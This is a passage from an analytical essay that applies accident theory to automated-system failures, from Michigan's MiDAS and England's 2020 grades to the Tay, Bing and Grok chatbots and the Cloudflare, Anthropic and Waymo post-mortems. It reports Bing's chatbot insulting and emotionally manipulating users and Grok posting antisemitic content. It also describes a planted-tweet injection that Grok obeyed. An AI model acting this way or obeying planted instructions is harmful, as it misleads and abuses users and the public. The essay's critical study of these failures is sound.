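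Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives an error rate of 92%, but that figure is based only on appeals, in which 8% of fraud findings were upheld. It would be expected to overstate the overall error rate, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal, but the state's review shows that it did not do so by much.

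A fuller review later found errors in 85% of about 40,000 cases that the computer had decided alone, and in 44% of about 22,600 cases in which a person had some part. Even the lower rate is far too high for accusations of fraud. Human involvement may have halved the error rate, though the two groups of cases probably differed in other ways.

The rules were simple. Claimants who sued alleged that MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, the same error as Robodebt's but over a shorter period. MiDAS sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of guilt. The main missing defences were human review of each accusation and proper notice, without which people could not appeal in time. The state auditor found in April 2016 that notice had been inadequate in 2014.

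It is less clear who warned the agency before the launch. Once the system was running, the rate of successful appeals should have alerted it to the problem. In 2015, Michigan stopped using the computer alone to decide fraud cases, and in 2022 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action. In December 2023, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced plans to replace its "antiquated" technology (*UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed*, 2023).

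### England's 2020 exam grades

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The education secretary told Ofqual, the exams regulator, to produce grades with a national distribution similar to that of earlier years. Teachers' predictions alone would not do this, since they were much higher than exam results.

Ofqual therefore asked each school to rank its students in every subject. Its formula predicted the school's spread of grades mainly from the previous three years' results, adjusted for how well the current students had done in earlier exams. Ofqual then assigned those grades in rank order. If nobody at a school had recently earned the top grade in physics, even an outstanding student was unlikely to get it.

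When A-level results, which decide university places, came out on 13 August, about 39% of grades (roughly 280,000) were lower than teachers had proposed. Fewer than 280,000 students were affected, since most take three subjects. After four days of protest, the government let students keep their teachers' grades where these were higher. It did not set up a general compensation scheme. Some students had by then lost their first-choice university place, and universities had to find room for many more qualified applicants than planned.

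Ofqual had warnings before results day. In July, a parliamentary committee urged it to publish its model in time for others to examine it. Scotland had used a similar approach and abandoned its adjusted grades two days before England released its results. The missing defence was a workable appeal for individuals. Students could not appeal simply by arguing that the formula had misjudged them, and the government was still changing the grounds for appeal in the week of the results.

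Ofqual had a harder problem than the benefits agencies, because no method could have determined what each student would have scored in an exam that never took place. Teachers' grades were also unfair. They raised the share of A-level grades at A or above from about a quarter to 38%, and students with cautious teachers lost out. But each student gets only one set of results, and a formula that gets the national distribution right can still give many students the wrong grades.

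### Did the harm come from the connections?

A defender of Perrow could argue that no single office caused these harms. In Australia, the tax office held yearly income figures that were adequate for tax. DHS converted them to fortnightly figures, debt collectors pursued the resulting debts, and the tribunals that rejected individual debts had no power to end the scheme. Some of the connections also failed in unplanned ways, so the system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, or counted wages twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

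These faults added to the harm, but averaging produced false debts without them. Amato's file shows roughly how much each contributed. DHS had wrongly included a fortnight for which it had never paid her, and correcting this cut the alleged debt, before the penalty, from $2,924.28 to $2,504.42. Averaging accounts for practically all of the remaining debt. The worst interaction was between old addresses and the rule that people who didn't reply owed a debt, and it was foreseeable from the pilots.

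The connections also spread out responsibility. DSS had the legal objection, DHS ran the scheme, and the Ombudsman had only what both chose to disclose. This resembles the memo that went astray before Three Mile Island, except that people at Babcock & Wilcox forgot or misunderstood the warning, while some Australian officials concealed theirs. In any case, the coupling was loose, since DHS paused the scheme in January 2017 and could have left it off.

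Robodebt was a latent-condition accident until about the start of 2017, and a violation contributed to it from the beginning. The harm after that was not an accident, because ministers and senior officials had ample evidence that the scheme was producing false debts, yet it still ran for almost three more years. The *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* identify the same turning point, and Beach thought the case for deliberate or reckless illegality was stronger from 2017 onwards.

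In the Netherlands, the model concentrated suspicion on certain families, and the repayment rule made that suspicion ruinous. Anyone who had followed a few families' files from selection to appeal could have seen how the two combined. The affair was therefore also a latent-condition accident, though that description is hard to defend for the period after the warnings of 2017. The authority broke privacy law by keeping the nationality data, but it has not been established whether the people who built the model knew this.

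MiDAS was a latent-condition accident, because checking a sample of its accusations by hand before launch would have exposed the problem. The evidence does not establish whether its managers were mistaken about its accuracy or accepted the errors to save money.

England's grades come closest to Perrow's calculated risk, and under the five questions they are also a latent-condition accident. One effect looks like an unplanned interaction. Ofqual relied on teachers' grades for very small classes, because a few past results are a poor basis for a prediction. Private schools have more small classes, so they kept more of their teachers' generous grades, and their share of grades at A or above rose more than twice as much as at comprehensive schools. Nobody seems to have wanted this. But Ofqual knew that teachers were generous and that the formula would not apply to very small classes, and comparing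 types of school before results day would have revealed the effect.

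## The decision to release: public chatbot failures from Tay to Grok

Ofqual released England's A-level grades on a single day, so it could not discover the formula's faults on a small group of students first. That was a deployment decision, a choice about when, where, to whom and with what limits to release a system, which is separate from a fault in the model. If a bank's chatbot insults one customer in 10,000, the fault is in the model. But the bank decides whether the chatbot answers 200 employees for a month or posts in public under the bank's name, how long a conversation can last, and who can switch it off.

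Outsiders can judge the decision to release a model more easily than they can judge the model itself. Perhaps nobody can explain why a model produced a particular sentence, but a launch has a date, and somebody had the authority to postpone it. Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released three chatbots between 2016 and 2025 that failed publicly in rather similar ways. Their failures raise the question of whether an accident that surprised one company should still have surprised the next.

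### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its designers wanted it to sound like a good-natured young American woman. Within hours, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it began parroting users and then generated racially and politically charged posts of its own. Some users told it to repeat what they typed. Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

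A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft's research division, apologised and took responsibility. He wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one. He did not explain what the vulnerability was.

The missing explanation matters because Tay's posts had at least two sources. A bot that repeats whatever strangers type will repeat slurs, and Microsoft could have foreseen this without research. A year earlier, the news site Gawker had tricked an automated Coca-Cola account into tweeting lines from *Mein Kampf*. The posts that Tay composed itself are harder to assess. They may have come from an unexpected effect of learning from many hostile users at once.

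Lee promised to bring Tay back only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent. Five days later the company accidentally put it back on Twitter during a test, and it posted about drugs, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

### Bing Chat

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. It ran on GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, and was open only to people who had joined a waiting list. Before the release, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), red teams of experts tried to provoke harmful output from GPT-4, starting in late summer 2022, and others then tested the Bing chatbot itself.

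Reporters soon published some disturbing conversations. The chatbot's replies to Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press called him ugly and compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the *New York Times* columnist Roose (2023) described a long exchange in which the chatbot's replies gave its name as Sydney, declared love for him and claimed that he didn't love his wife. When Roose asked for help buying a rake, he got sensible advice, followed by more declarations of love.

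Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, traced the problem to sessions of 15 or more questions. It gave two likely causes: a long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft added that this took a lot of prompting and that most people would not encounter it.

In a second post, Microsoft then limited users to five turns (one question and one reply each) per session and 50 per day. It said that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, put the number of testers at about a million, so if each had held one conversation, some 10,000 would have been that long. Mehdi described the published cases as "a handful", but outsiders can't tell how many of the other long conversations went wrong.

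Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such problems "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mehdi said the company had not expected conversations lasting hours.

An earlier sign had come on 23 November 2022, when Deepa Gupta, a user in India, complained on Microsoft's support forum that a chatbot called Sydney had turned rude after she compared it to a robot. When she threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would believe her and that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Mollman (2023), in *'You are irrelevant and doomed'*, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft acknowledged that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing, based on earlier models, and that the company had been testing the feature in India since late 2020. The software developer Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, noted that the complaint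 came a week before ChatGPT's release.

The complaint did not reach the people who needed it. Matsakis (2023) reports in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot 'Sydney'* that a customer service representative replied on the forum by asking whether this was a Bing issue. Mikhail Parakhin, the executive in charge, tweeted in February that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then conceded that his team had missed some cases. Something similar happened, on a larger scale, to the Babcock & Wilcox memo before Three Mile Island. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against rushing GPT-4 into Bing without further training, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*.

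Scott's claim is hard to accept, because a tester could have found this problem by continuing to type. By April, Microsoft was describing a program that simulated a user's conversations with Bing, and those conversations could in principle be long. It might still have missed some of the behaviour, because it checked for listed types of harmful content, and a declaration of love may not have been on the list.

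The way Microsoft released the chatbot is easier to defend. It limited access with a waiting list, monitored what happened and imposed a cap within two weeks. The waiting list and the cap were defences in Reason's sense, and they probably kept the harm small. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepted that a company trying to anticipate every interaction would lose to its competitors, but still thought the release was irresponsible for a product that would reach so many people.

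### Grok in May 2025

xAI's chatbot, Grok, answers people on X, Musk's social network, when they tag it in a post. Bing's replies had gone to one person at a time, but these go out in public. Replying in public is itself a deployment decision, and it makes every bad answer a publication.

Grok's behaviour depends partly on its system prompt, the instructions that xAI supplies to the model with each user's message. At 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody at xAI changed this prompt. For much of that day, Grok answered questions about baseball, video games and a dog show with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. Newsday (2025) reported that xAI said the next day that an employee had made an "unauthorized modification" telling Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's code review. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University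 of Maryland, thought somebody had hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended.

Based on xAI's account, the employee's change was an active failure, specifically a violation. The latent condition was that one person could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions alone. xAI had good reason to know this from an incident in February, when users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said an employee had added it without asking anyone.

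Nobody outside xAI can check whether the May change was unauthorised. The replies echoed views that Musk often expresses, and the company did not name the employee. If a manager had approved the change, the political message would have been deliberate, and only its appearance in answers about baseball would have been an accident.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to monitor its output around the clock and to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review. Less than two months later it had a worse failure.

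### Sixteen hours in July

On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Over the same holiday weekend, the company changed the published system prompt. Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that Grok now had instructions to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Willison quotes the full second instruction, which included the condition that such claims be "well substantiated".

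On 8 July, Grok produced a stream of antisemitic posts. Some replies named Hitler as the right person to deal with "anti-white hate", and others adopted the name MechaHitler. A letter from lawmakers to Musk reported more than 100 repetitions of one antisemitic trope in an hour (U.S. Senate, 2025). Some of the posts began with a troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg. CBS News reported that Grok several times generated an admission that it had identified the wrong person, then produced more antisemitic remarks about her, sometimes in the same conversation.

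xAI's explanation appears at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to "an upstream code path", software that prepares material before it reaches the model, brought back a set of deprecated instructions. Deprecated code is code that programmers have marked as obsolete but not removed. The update was live for 16 hours. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, which are experiments that remove one element at a time to see whether the behaviour stops. It blamed three instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and be engaging.

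In a letter to members of Congress the following month, xAI's head of legal affairs called the episode "a bug, plain and simple", according to Jewish Insider. Senator Jacky Rosen, who had led a separate letter, complained that the company had answered none of that letter's questions, according to her office.

Several people doubted xAI's explanation. Before xAI published it, Willison (2025) had guessed that the new lines in the public prompt were responsible. He later noticed that the line about offending people never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts, so the public could not have spotted it, despite the promise made in May. Willison also quoted Ian Bicking, who found it "very credulous" to blame a system prompt at all, since a small change of instructions could not push other companies' models into Nazism. The Decoder pointed to Musk's stated wish to train Grok on "politically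 incorrect facts".

Musk's account did not quite match his company's. On 12 July he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative, 2025). xAI said in a statement the same day that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, according to NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*.

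The timing partly supports xAI's account, because the worst posts came within a day of the upstream update rather than straight after the public prompt changed. But the public prompt also had an effect. *New York Times* tests summarised by The Decoder found that Grok's answers on political violence had shifted to the right by 6 July, before the upstream update. This shift was far milder than praising Hitler, but it suggests that xAI had already been pushing Grok in the same direction when the old instructions took effect.

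xAI's claim about the model is the weakest part of its account. Removing instructions one at a time can show which of them the behaviour depended on. It can't clear the model, because the model stayed the same throughout. For that, xAI would have had to give the same instructions and the same posts to a different model. Bicking's remark predicts that a different model would have behaved better, though he reported no test either.

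### Leftover code or a new combination

If xAI's explanation is right, the July failure looks like a clear case of a latent condition, which Reason also calls a "resident pathogen." Somebody left obsolete instructions in the code, where they did nothing until an unrelated update activated them. Programmers know that leftover code is a hazard and routinely delete it. xAI could also have tested the updated system on a few hundred hostile threads before letting it post.

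The defence that xAI had built after May also did not prevent this failure. The company had promised to review changes to the prompt, but these instructions returned through a change to other software. The defence covered one instance of the problem, an employee editing the prompt, but not the general problem of unreviewed changes to what the model reads.

Some evidence also supports Perrow's explanation. The instructions were deprecated, so Grok had presumably used them before without a failure like the 16 hours in which it praised Hitler. If so, they became dangerous only in combination with something new. Possible factors include the "politically incorrect" line in the public prompt, a newer version of the model, and the trolls posting that week. Two of the three instructions would look harmless to most reviewers, since a customer service manual might also advise matching the customer's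 tone. xAI also found that the instructions made Grok reinforce leanings that users had already triggered in a thread, which created a feedback loop where one bad reply made the next more likely.

The coupling was fairly loose. The failure lasted sixteen hours, from 11 p.m. to 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said it noticed the replies that morning, so somebody had at least three hours to switch Grok off, and could have done so before understanding the cause.

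The choice between the two explanations depends on question 4, whether anyone could reasonably have foreseen the combination. Microsoft had publicly described the central part of it more than two years earlier, in a February 2023 post that listed the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone as a cause of Bing's bad behaviour. In its old instructions, xAI deliberately told Grok to reflect the user's tone.

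How posts on X could steer Grok was also public knowledge. In February 2025, Fabian Stelzer tweeted an invented word and a hidden instruction. When someone later used the word in a question to Grok, Grok found the tweet and followed the instruction, answering with a haiku. Willison, who reported the trick, called X one of the most hostile environments he could imagine for this kind of attack. The haiku was harmless, but an engineer who had seen it would have known that strangers could influence Grok's replies.

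### What precedent changes

An interaction stops being unforeseeable once somebody publishes an account of it. Suppose the posts Tay composed for itself came from an effect that careful engineers had looked for and missed. Tay would have been a system accident in 2016. A company that released a similar bot in 2023 and got the same result could not claim that the failure was unforeseeable, even if its engineers were just as surprised. The answer to question 4 therefore depends on when the system was released, and each verdict needs to include that date.

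| Case | What the company could have known by then | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | People would try to abuse a public bot | Latent-condition for the repeated posts, undetermined for those Tay composed |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Tay, the complaint from India and OpenAI's warning | Latent-condition |
| Grok, May 2025 | One employee had changed the prompt alone in February | Latent-condition |
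| Grok, July 2025 | Microsoft's account of mirrored tone and Stelzer's planted tweet | Latent-condition |

The verdict on the July incident does not depend on which account of the cause is correct. If the public prompt caused the failure, xAI had added the relevant wording about two days earlier and could have tested it first. If the model caused it, xAI had released a model that a few sentences could lead to produce propaganda, a flaw that testing can also find. The verdict would change to "both" if xAI's records showed that it had tested the same instructions on the same model with hostile threads and seen nothing wrong.

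Matsakis argued that Microsoft's executives should have known that chatbots "go off the rails", particularly when users provoke them. This is too general to count as a warning, since it would fit any chatbot failure and suggests no precaution except not releasing a chatbot. Gupta's complaint is better evidence because it described particular behaviour in a direct predecessor of the product, although it did not mention the length of the conversation, which Microsoft later identified as a cause. Tay is also not an exact precedent for Bing, because Tay's attackers were organised and malicious, while Roose was a curious journalist. In both cases, though, the user's words pulled the chatbot's tone away from what its designers wanted. A cap on turns addresses that problem even if nobody predicts the specific result, such as Bing's declaration of love to Roose.

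Scott said on a podcast that Tay had been a catalysing event for Microsoft, which had needed to solve these problems to avoid similar mistakes. A company that says it has learned from an accident can hardly call the next one of the same type unforeseeable. xAI had not released Tay or Bing, but newspapers had reported the failures of both. By contrast, nobody had told the operators at Three Mile Island about the incident at Davis-Besse.

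Perrow would probably reply that precedent helps only with repeats, and that complex systems can always fail in new combinations. A small incident a week after Grok's July failure seems at first to support him. When asked for its surname, xAI's newly released model, Grok 4, had none, so it searched the internet, found a viral meme about the MechaHitler posts and gave "MechaHitler" as its name. xAI had removed the old instructions, but the failure they caused had produced the meme that led to the next one. Nobody designed that loop, and it is the best candidate for a system accident in Grok's history, though it did little harm.

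Yet Grok's reliance on outside sources about itself also had a precedent. In February 2023, Bing's hostile replies to O'Brien began with complaints about news coverage of its mistakes. Anyone who remembered that exchange could have asked what a chatbot with a search engine would do with stories about itself. But that would have taken unusual foresight, and it seems harsh to blame xAI for not asking. xAI responded by instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

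The people who release a product sometimes foresee that a failure may recur. In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok generated large numbers of sexualised images of real women, and sometimes of minors (Satter, Wang and Dastin, 2026). xAI said in January that it had added measures to block such requests. In a May 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, described "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes designed to produce "less reserved" output, as quoted in PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk*. SpaceX listed nonconsensual or exploitative imagery among the possible results, according to Gizmodo.

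The filing does not show that xAI had weighed the danger beforehand, because a company selling shares has to list its risks and this filing came after the images had spread. But the failure required no unforeseen interaction, since users asked for the images and Grok made them. The measures xAI added in January were deployment limits it could have imposed at launch. As of May 2026, the failure counts as a latent-condition accident, and quite possibly an accepted risk.

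## Unforeseen interactions in machine learning software

Grok's failure in July 2025 began when an update to one piece of software brought back obsolete instructions in another. Engineers had been describing hidden connections of this kind for a decade. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, published in 2015 by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, listed the ones they had met at Google. Technical debt is programmers' term for the extra work that quick solutions create later. Machine learning adds to this debt because much of a system's behaviour depends on data, and few tools can trace which parts rely on which data.

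If Perrow's theory holds anywhere in AI, it should hold for systems like these. Cloudflare, Anthropic and Waymo have published detailed accounts of failures that look like system accidents. A company benefits from calling its failure unforeseeable, so these accounts are better evidence of what happened than of whether anyone could have prevented it.

### How hidden connections form

The weights on a model's inputs depend on one another, so changing one input alters the weights on the rest. Sculley and colleagues summarize this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and call it entanglement.

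Suppose the bank's fraud model has two inputs, one based on the location of a payment and one on the shop's history. Each equals how suspicious the payment really is plus a random error. The true value varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and so does each error. The most accurate linear score is then:

score = 1/3 × location + 1/3 × shop

A separate program, which another team maintains, blocks any payment that scores above 1.5. If everything follows a normal distribution, it blocks 3.3% of payments. The company that supplies the location data then improves it, halving the standard deviation of its error. When the bank retrains the model, the most accurate score becomes:

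score = 2/3 × location + 1/6 × shop

Nobody touched the shop input, but its weight has halved.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Payment with location 1, shop 4 | 1.67, blocked | 1.33, allowed |
| Payment with location 3, shop 0 | 1.00, allowed | 2.00, blocked |
| Share of all payments blocked | 3.3% | 5.0% |

The new model is more accurate, but the other team's program now blocks 50% more payments, and the clerks who review them fall behind. Keeping the old weights would not avoid the problem, because the better data would then cut the share of payments blocked to 2.5%. The bank could recalculate the threshold from fresh data whenever the model changes, but only if the people who retrain the model know about the threshold.

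If the model's owners don't know that the blocking program uses the model's output, the program is an undeclared consumer. Sculley and colleagues describe this as "hidden tight coupling". In Perrow's terms, "hidden" corresponds to interactive complexity, because nobody can see the path between the two parts. The coupling is tight only if a change reaches the consumer before anyone can step in.

The location data is an unstable data dependency, an input that somebody else can change at any time. This creates tight coupling. A common remedy is to use a frozen copy until somebody has checked the new version. The copy becomes outdated, but it provides the kind of slack that Perrow recommended.

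Feedback loops add interactive complexity. A model may influence the data it later learns from, and two systems may influence each other through the outside world, as when two investment firms' models react to each other's trades. Slow loops are the hardest to notice, though they leave more time to intervene.

A large machine learning system has settings for which inputs to use, which faulty dates to skip and much else. In a mature system, these settings can fill far more lines than the conventional code. Sculley and colleagues observed that engineers often treat settings as an afterthought and may not test them. Having so many settings makes the system more complex, and it also couples the parts tightly if a new setting takes effect everywhere at once.

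The paper reports experience and does not count failures, so it cannot show how often these connections do harm. Its best-known example comes from share trading, where Knight Capital lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. The later post-mortems support much of the list. They also support the paper's observation that learning and prediction are only a tiny fraction of the code in many such systems, because in all three cases the problems were mostly in the files, servers and staffing around the model. They add a problem the paper did not discuss, that of keeping results equivalent when a company runs one model on several kinds of chip.

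### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and shields them from attack. One of its products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists its features, the traits it uses to score requests. Cloudflare rebuilt this file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network.

Cloudflare (2025) published its account on the day of the outage. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database so that users could see details of some tables they could already reach indirectly. The program that built the feature file asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database it meant, and it now received duplicates. The file grew past a limit of 200 features, and the software that routes customers' traffic crashed on reading it. Customers' visitors began to see errors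 at 11:28. (Cloudflare was using only about 60 features, so a file that merely doubled, as the company describes, would not have reached the limit. It does not explain the difference.)

Most of the parts worked as intended. The database returned accurate results, the file spread quickly, and the routing software detected that the file was too long. But nobody had written code to handle that error, so the software stopped.

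Engineers were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. They restored an older version by 14:30, and all services were working by 17:06. Diagnosis was slow partly because the network kept recovering. Cloudflare was updating the database cluster gradually, so the file came out good or bad depending on which part of the cluster had answered. The intermittent errors looked like an attack, and Cloudflare had recently seen several large ones. Its status page, which runs on another company's equipment, failed at the same time by coincidence. Updating gradually is a standard precaution, but here it helped to mislead the engineers, which fits Perrow's view that safety measures can contribute to accidents.

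ThousandEyes, a network monitoring service owned by Cisco, took the outage as an example of how hard it is to predict the effects of changing one part of a distributed system. That fairly describes the whole chain, since few people would connect a database permission with a website going down. But Cloudflare only needed to expect that a file it generated itself might be faulty.

The precautions against this were ordinary, and Cloudflare already used one of them elsewhere. It released new software in stages, starting with its own employees, and automatically reversed a release if something went wrong, but it sent new settings to every data centre within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) conceded that such speed is useful but "rarely necessary". It also identified two points where the software could have fallen back on safe defaults and let traffic through. Ten years earlier, Sculley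 and colleagues had recommended that engineers automatically check basic facts about a configuration, including the number of features. Cloudflare did check that number, but only at a point where a failed check stopped traffic.

The outage was therefore a latent-condition accident in a very tightly coupled system. On 5 December, another settings change that took effect instantly cut off 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. Cloudflare had had only 17 days to rebuild the way settings spread, but the second outage makes it harder to regard the first as a freak combination of events. When Cloudflare finished the repairs in 2026, it wrote that its new coding rules would have prevented both outages by catching the errors before release. That judgement benefits from hindsight, though the main rule is simply to handle an error instead of crashing.

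### Anthropic, August and September 2025

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three separate faults.

| Fault | Started | Effect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs, rising to 16% in the worst hour | From 4 September |
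| Output corruption | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 to 12 September |

Misrouting reached so many people because of an unrelated change on 29 August, when Anthropic adjusted how it balanced the load between servers and unintentionally sent many more short requests to the wrong ones. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The system also tended to keep sending each user to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

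The compiler bug has a longer history. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and chooses among the more likely ones. In December 2024, engineers found that on Google's TPU chips the most likely token was occasionally missing from the choices, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they traced this to a mismatch in precision: some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so the most likely token could differ between steps. The engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary.

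But the workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. The compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together. The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

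On 12 September, Anthropic announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes, 38 days after the first fault appeared. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

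The episode was confusing, but that alone does not make it a system accident. The three faults did not cause one another. They interacted mainly by making each other harder to find, which prolonged the harm but did not cause it. Each fault should therefore be classified separately.

The misrouting was a latent-condition failure. Anthropic could have counted how many short requests reached the servers meant for long ones, and Sculley and colleagues had already advised monitoring live systems because tests before release are not sufficient. Anthropic acknowledged "critical gaps that we should have identified earlier". The company already tried changes on small groups first, but such a trial helps only if somebody can measure the damage. The output corruption cannot be classified either way, because Anthropic describes the faulty setting too briefly to show whether anyone should have caught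 it.

Of these cases, the compiler bug is the best candidate for a system accident. The bug was "latent", as Anthropic calls it, but the failure counts as a latent-condition accident only if somebody could have recognised the danger. The engineers had investigated the vanishing token, found a real cause and corrected it. The post-mortem contains no evidence that they or the compiler's developers knew of a second cause.

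The argument against calling this a system accident is that engineers had good reason to test for vanishing tokens when they removed a safeguard against them. The same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so they could have compared the two, though they would have caught the bug only if they had happened to try the right number of simultaneous requests. The failure could also be called an epistemic accident, since the engineers reasonably but wrongly believed that the problem was solved. But they were mistaken less about any one part than about how the workaround related to a bug it wasn't written to address. "System accident" is the better classification, though a tentative one. The harm was also modest by the standards of Perrow's examples.

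Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in March and April 2026. Three more changes made Claude Code's answers worse, and two of them overlapped. One was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, when a user returned after an idle hour, but a bug deleted it again at every later turn. The change passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments hid the bug when staff tried to reproduce it, and they took more than a week to find it. After what happened the previous September, Anthropic had good reason to expect that overlapping changes would make problems harder to diagnose, even if it could not have predicted this bug.

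Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug, although its staff had been preparing for the model for some weeks by then. Question 2 is whether a test was available at the time, so the answer may now change from month to month as AI reviewers improve.

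### Waymo, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for an answer before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company adopted these checks out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day.

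According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave its regulator, some traffic lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some of the stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights.

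The city's records suggest that the trouble started earlier and lasted longer. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. Another held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. The calls lasted two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it spent on hold. Reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency cautions that the effect of the cars is hard to separate from that of the power cut.

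This could happen without any part of Waymo's system breaking. The cars detected the dark traffic lights, requested help in uncertain cases and waited as their designers intended. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

A cautious rule can work for years and then fail within an hour because delays stay short until demand exceeds capacity. Suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If 36 arrive each minute, few cars wait long, but if 44 arrive, the queue grows by four cars a minute. After an hour, 240 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait six minutes. Stopped cars may then block others. Waymo's success in smaller outages was therefore poor evidence of how it would handle a large one. Its actual capacity is unknown.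 Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants, The Voice of San Francisco reported, but according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority, the company would not give the ratio of assistants to cars.

Waymo publicly explained the backlog within three days, so the cause was not hard to find, but the company had no early warning on the day. It has since added an alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights, and a way to notify cars of a power outage in an area so that they send fewer requests.

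The blocked cars formed a feedback loop, which supports Perrow's explanation, but the loop was foreseeable. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, called the road conditions "unusual – but still foreseeable". He and Matt Wansley had already urged companies and regulators to plan for emergencies in which driverless cars obstruct roads and overwhelm their remote assistants. That is close to what happened, so it counts as a warning, but a federal committee's advice in late 2024 to do "scenario planning" is too general to count. The hotline had also failed before. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without effective help, until the mayor texted Waymo.

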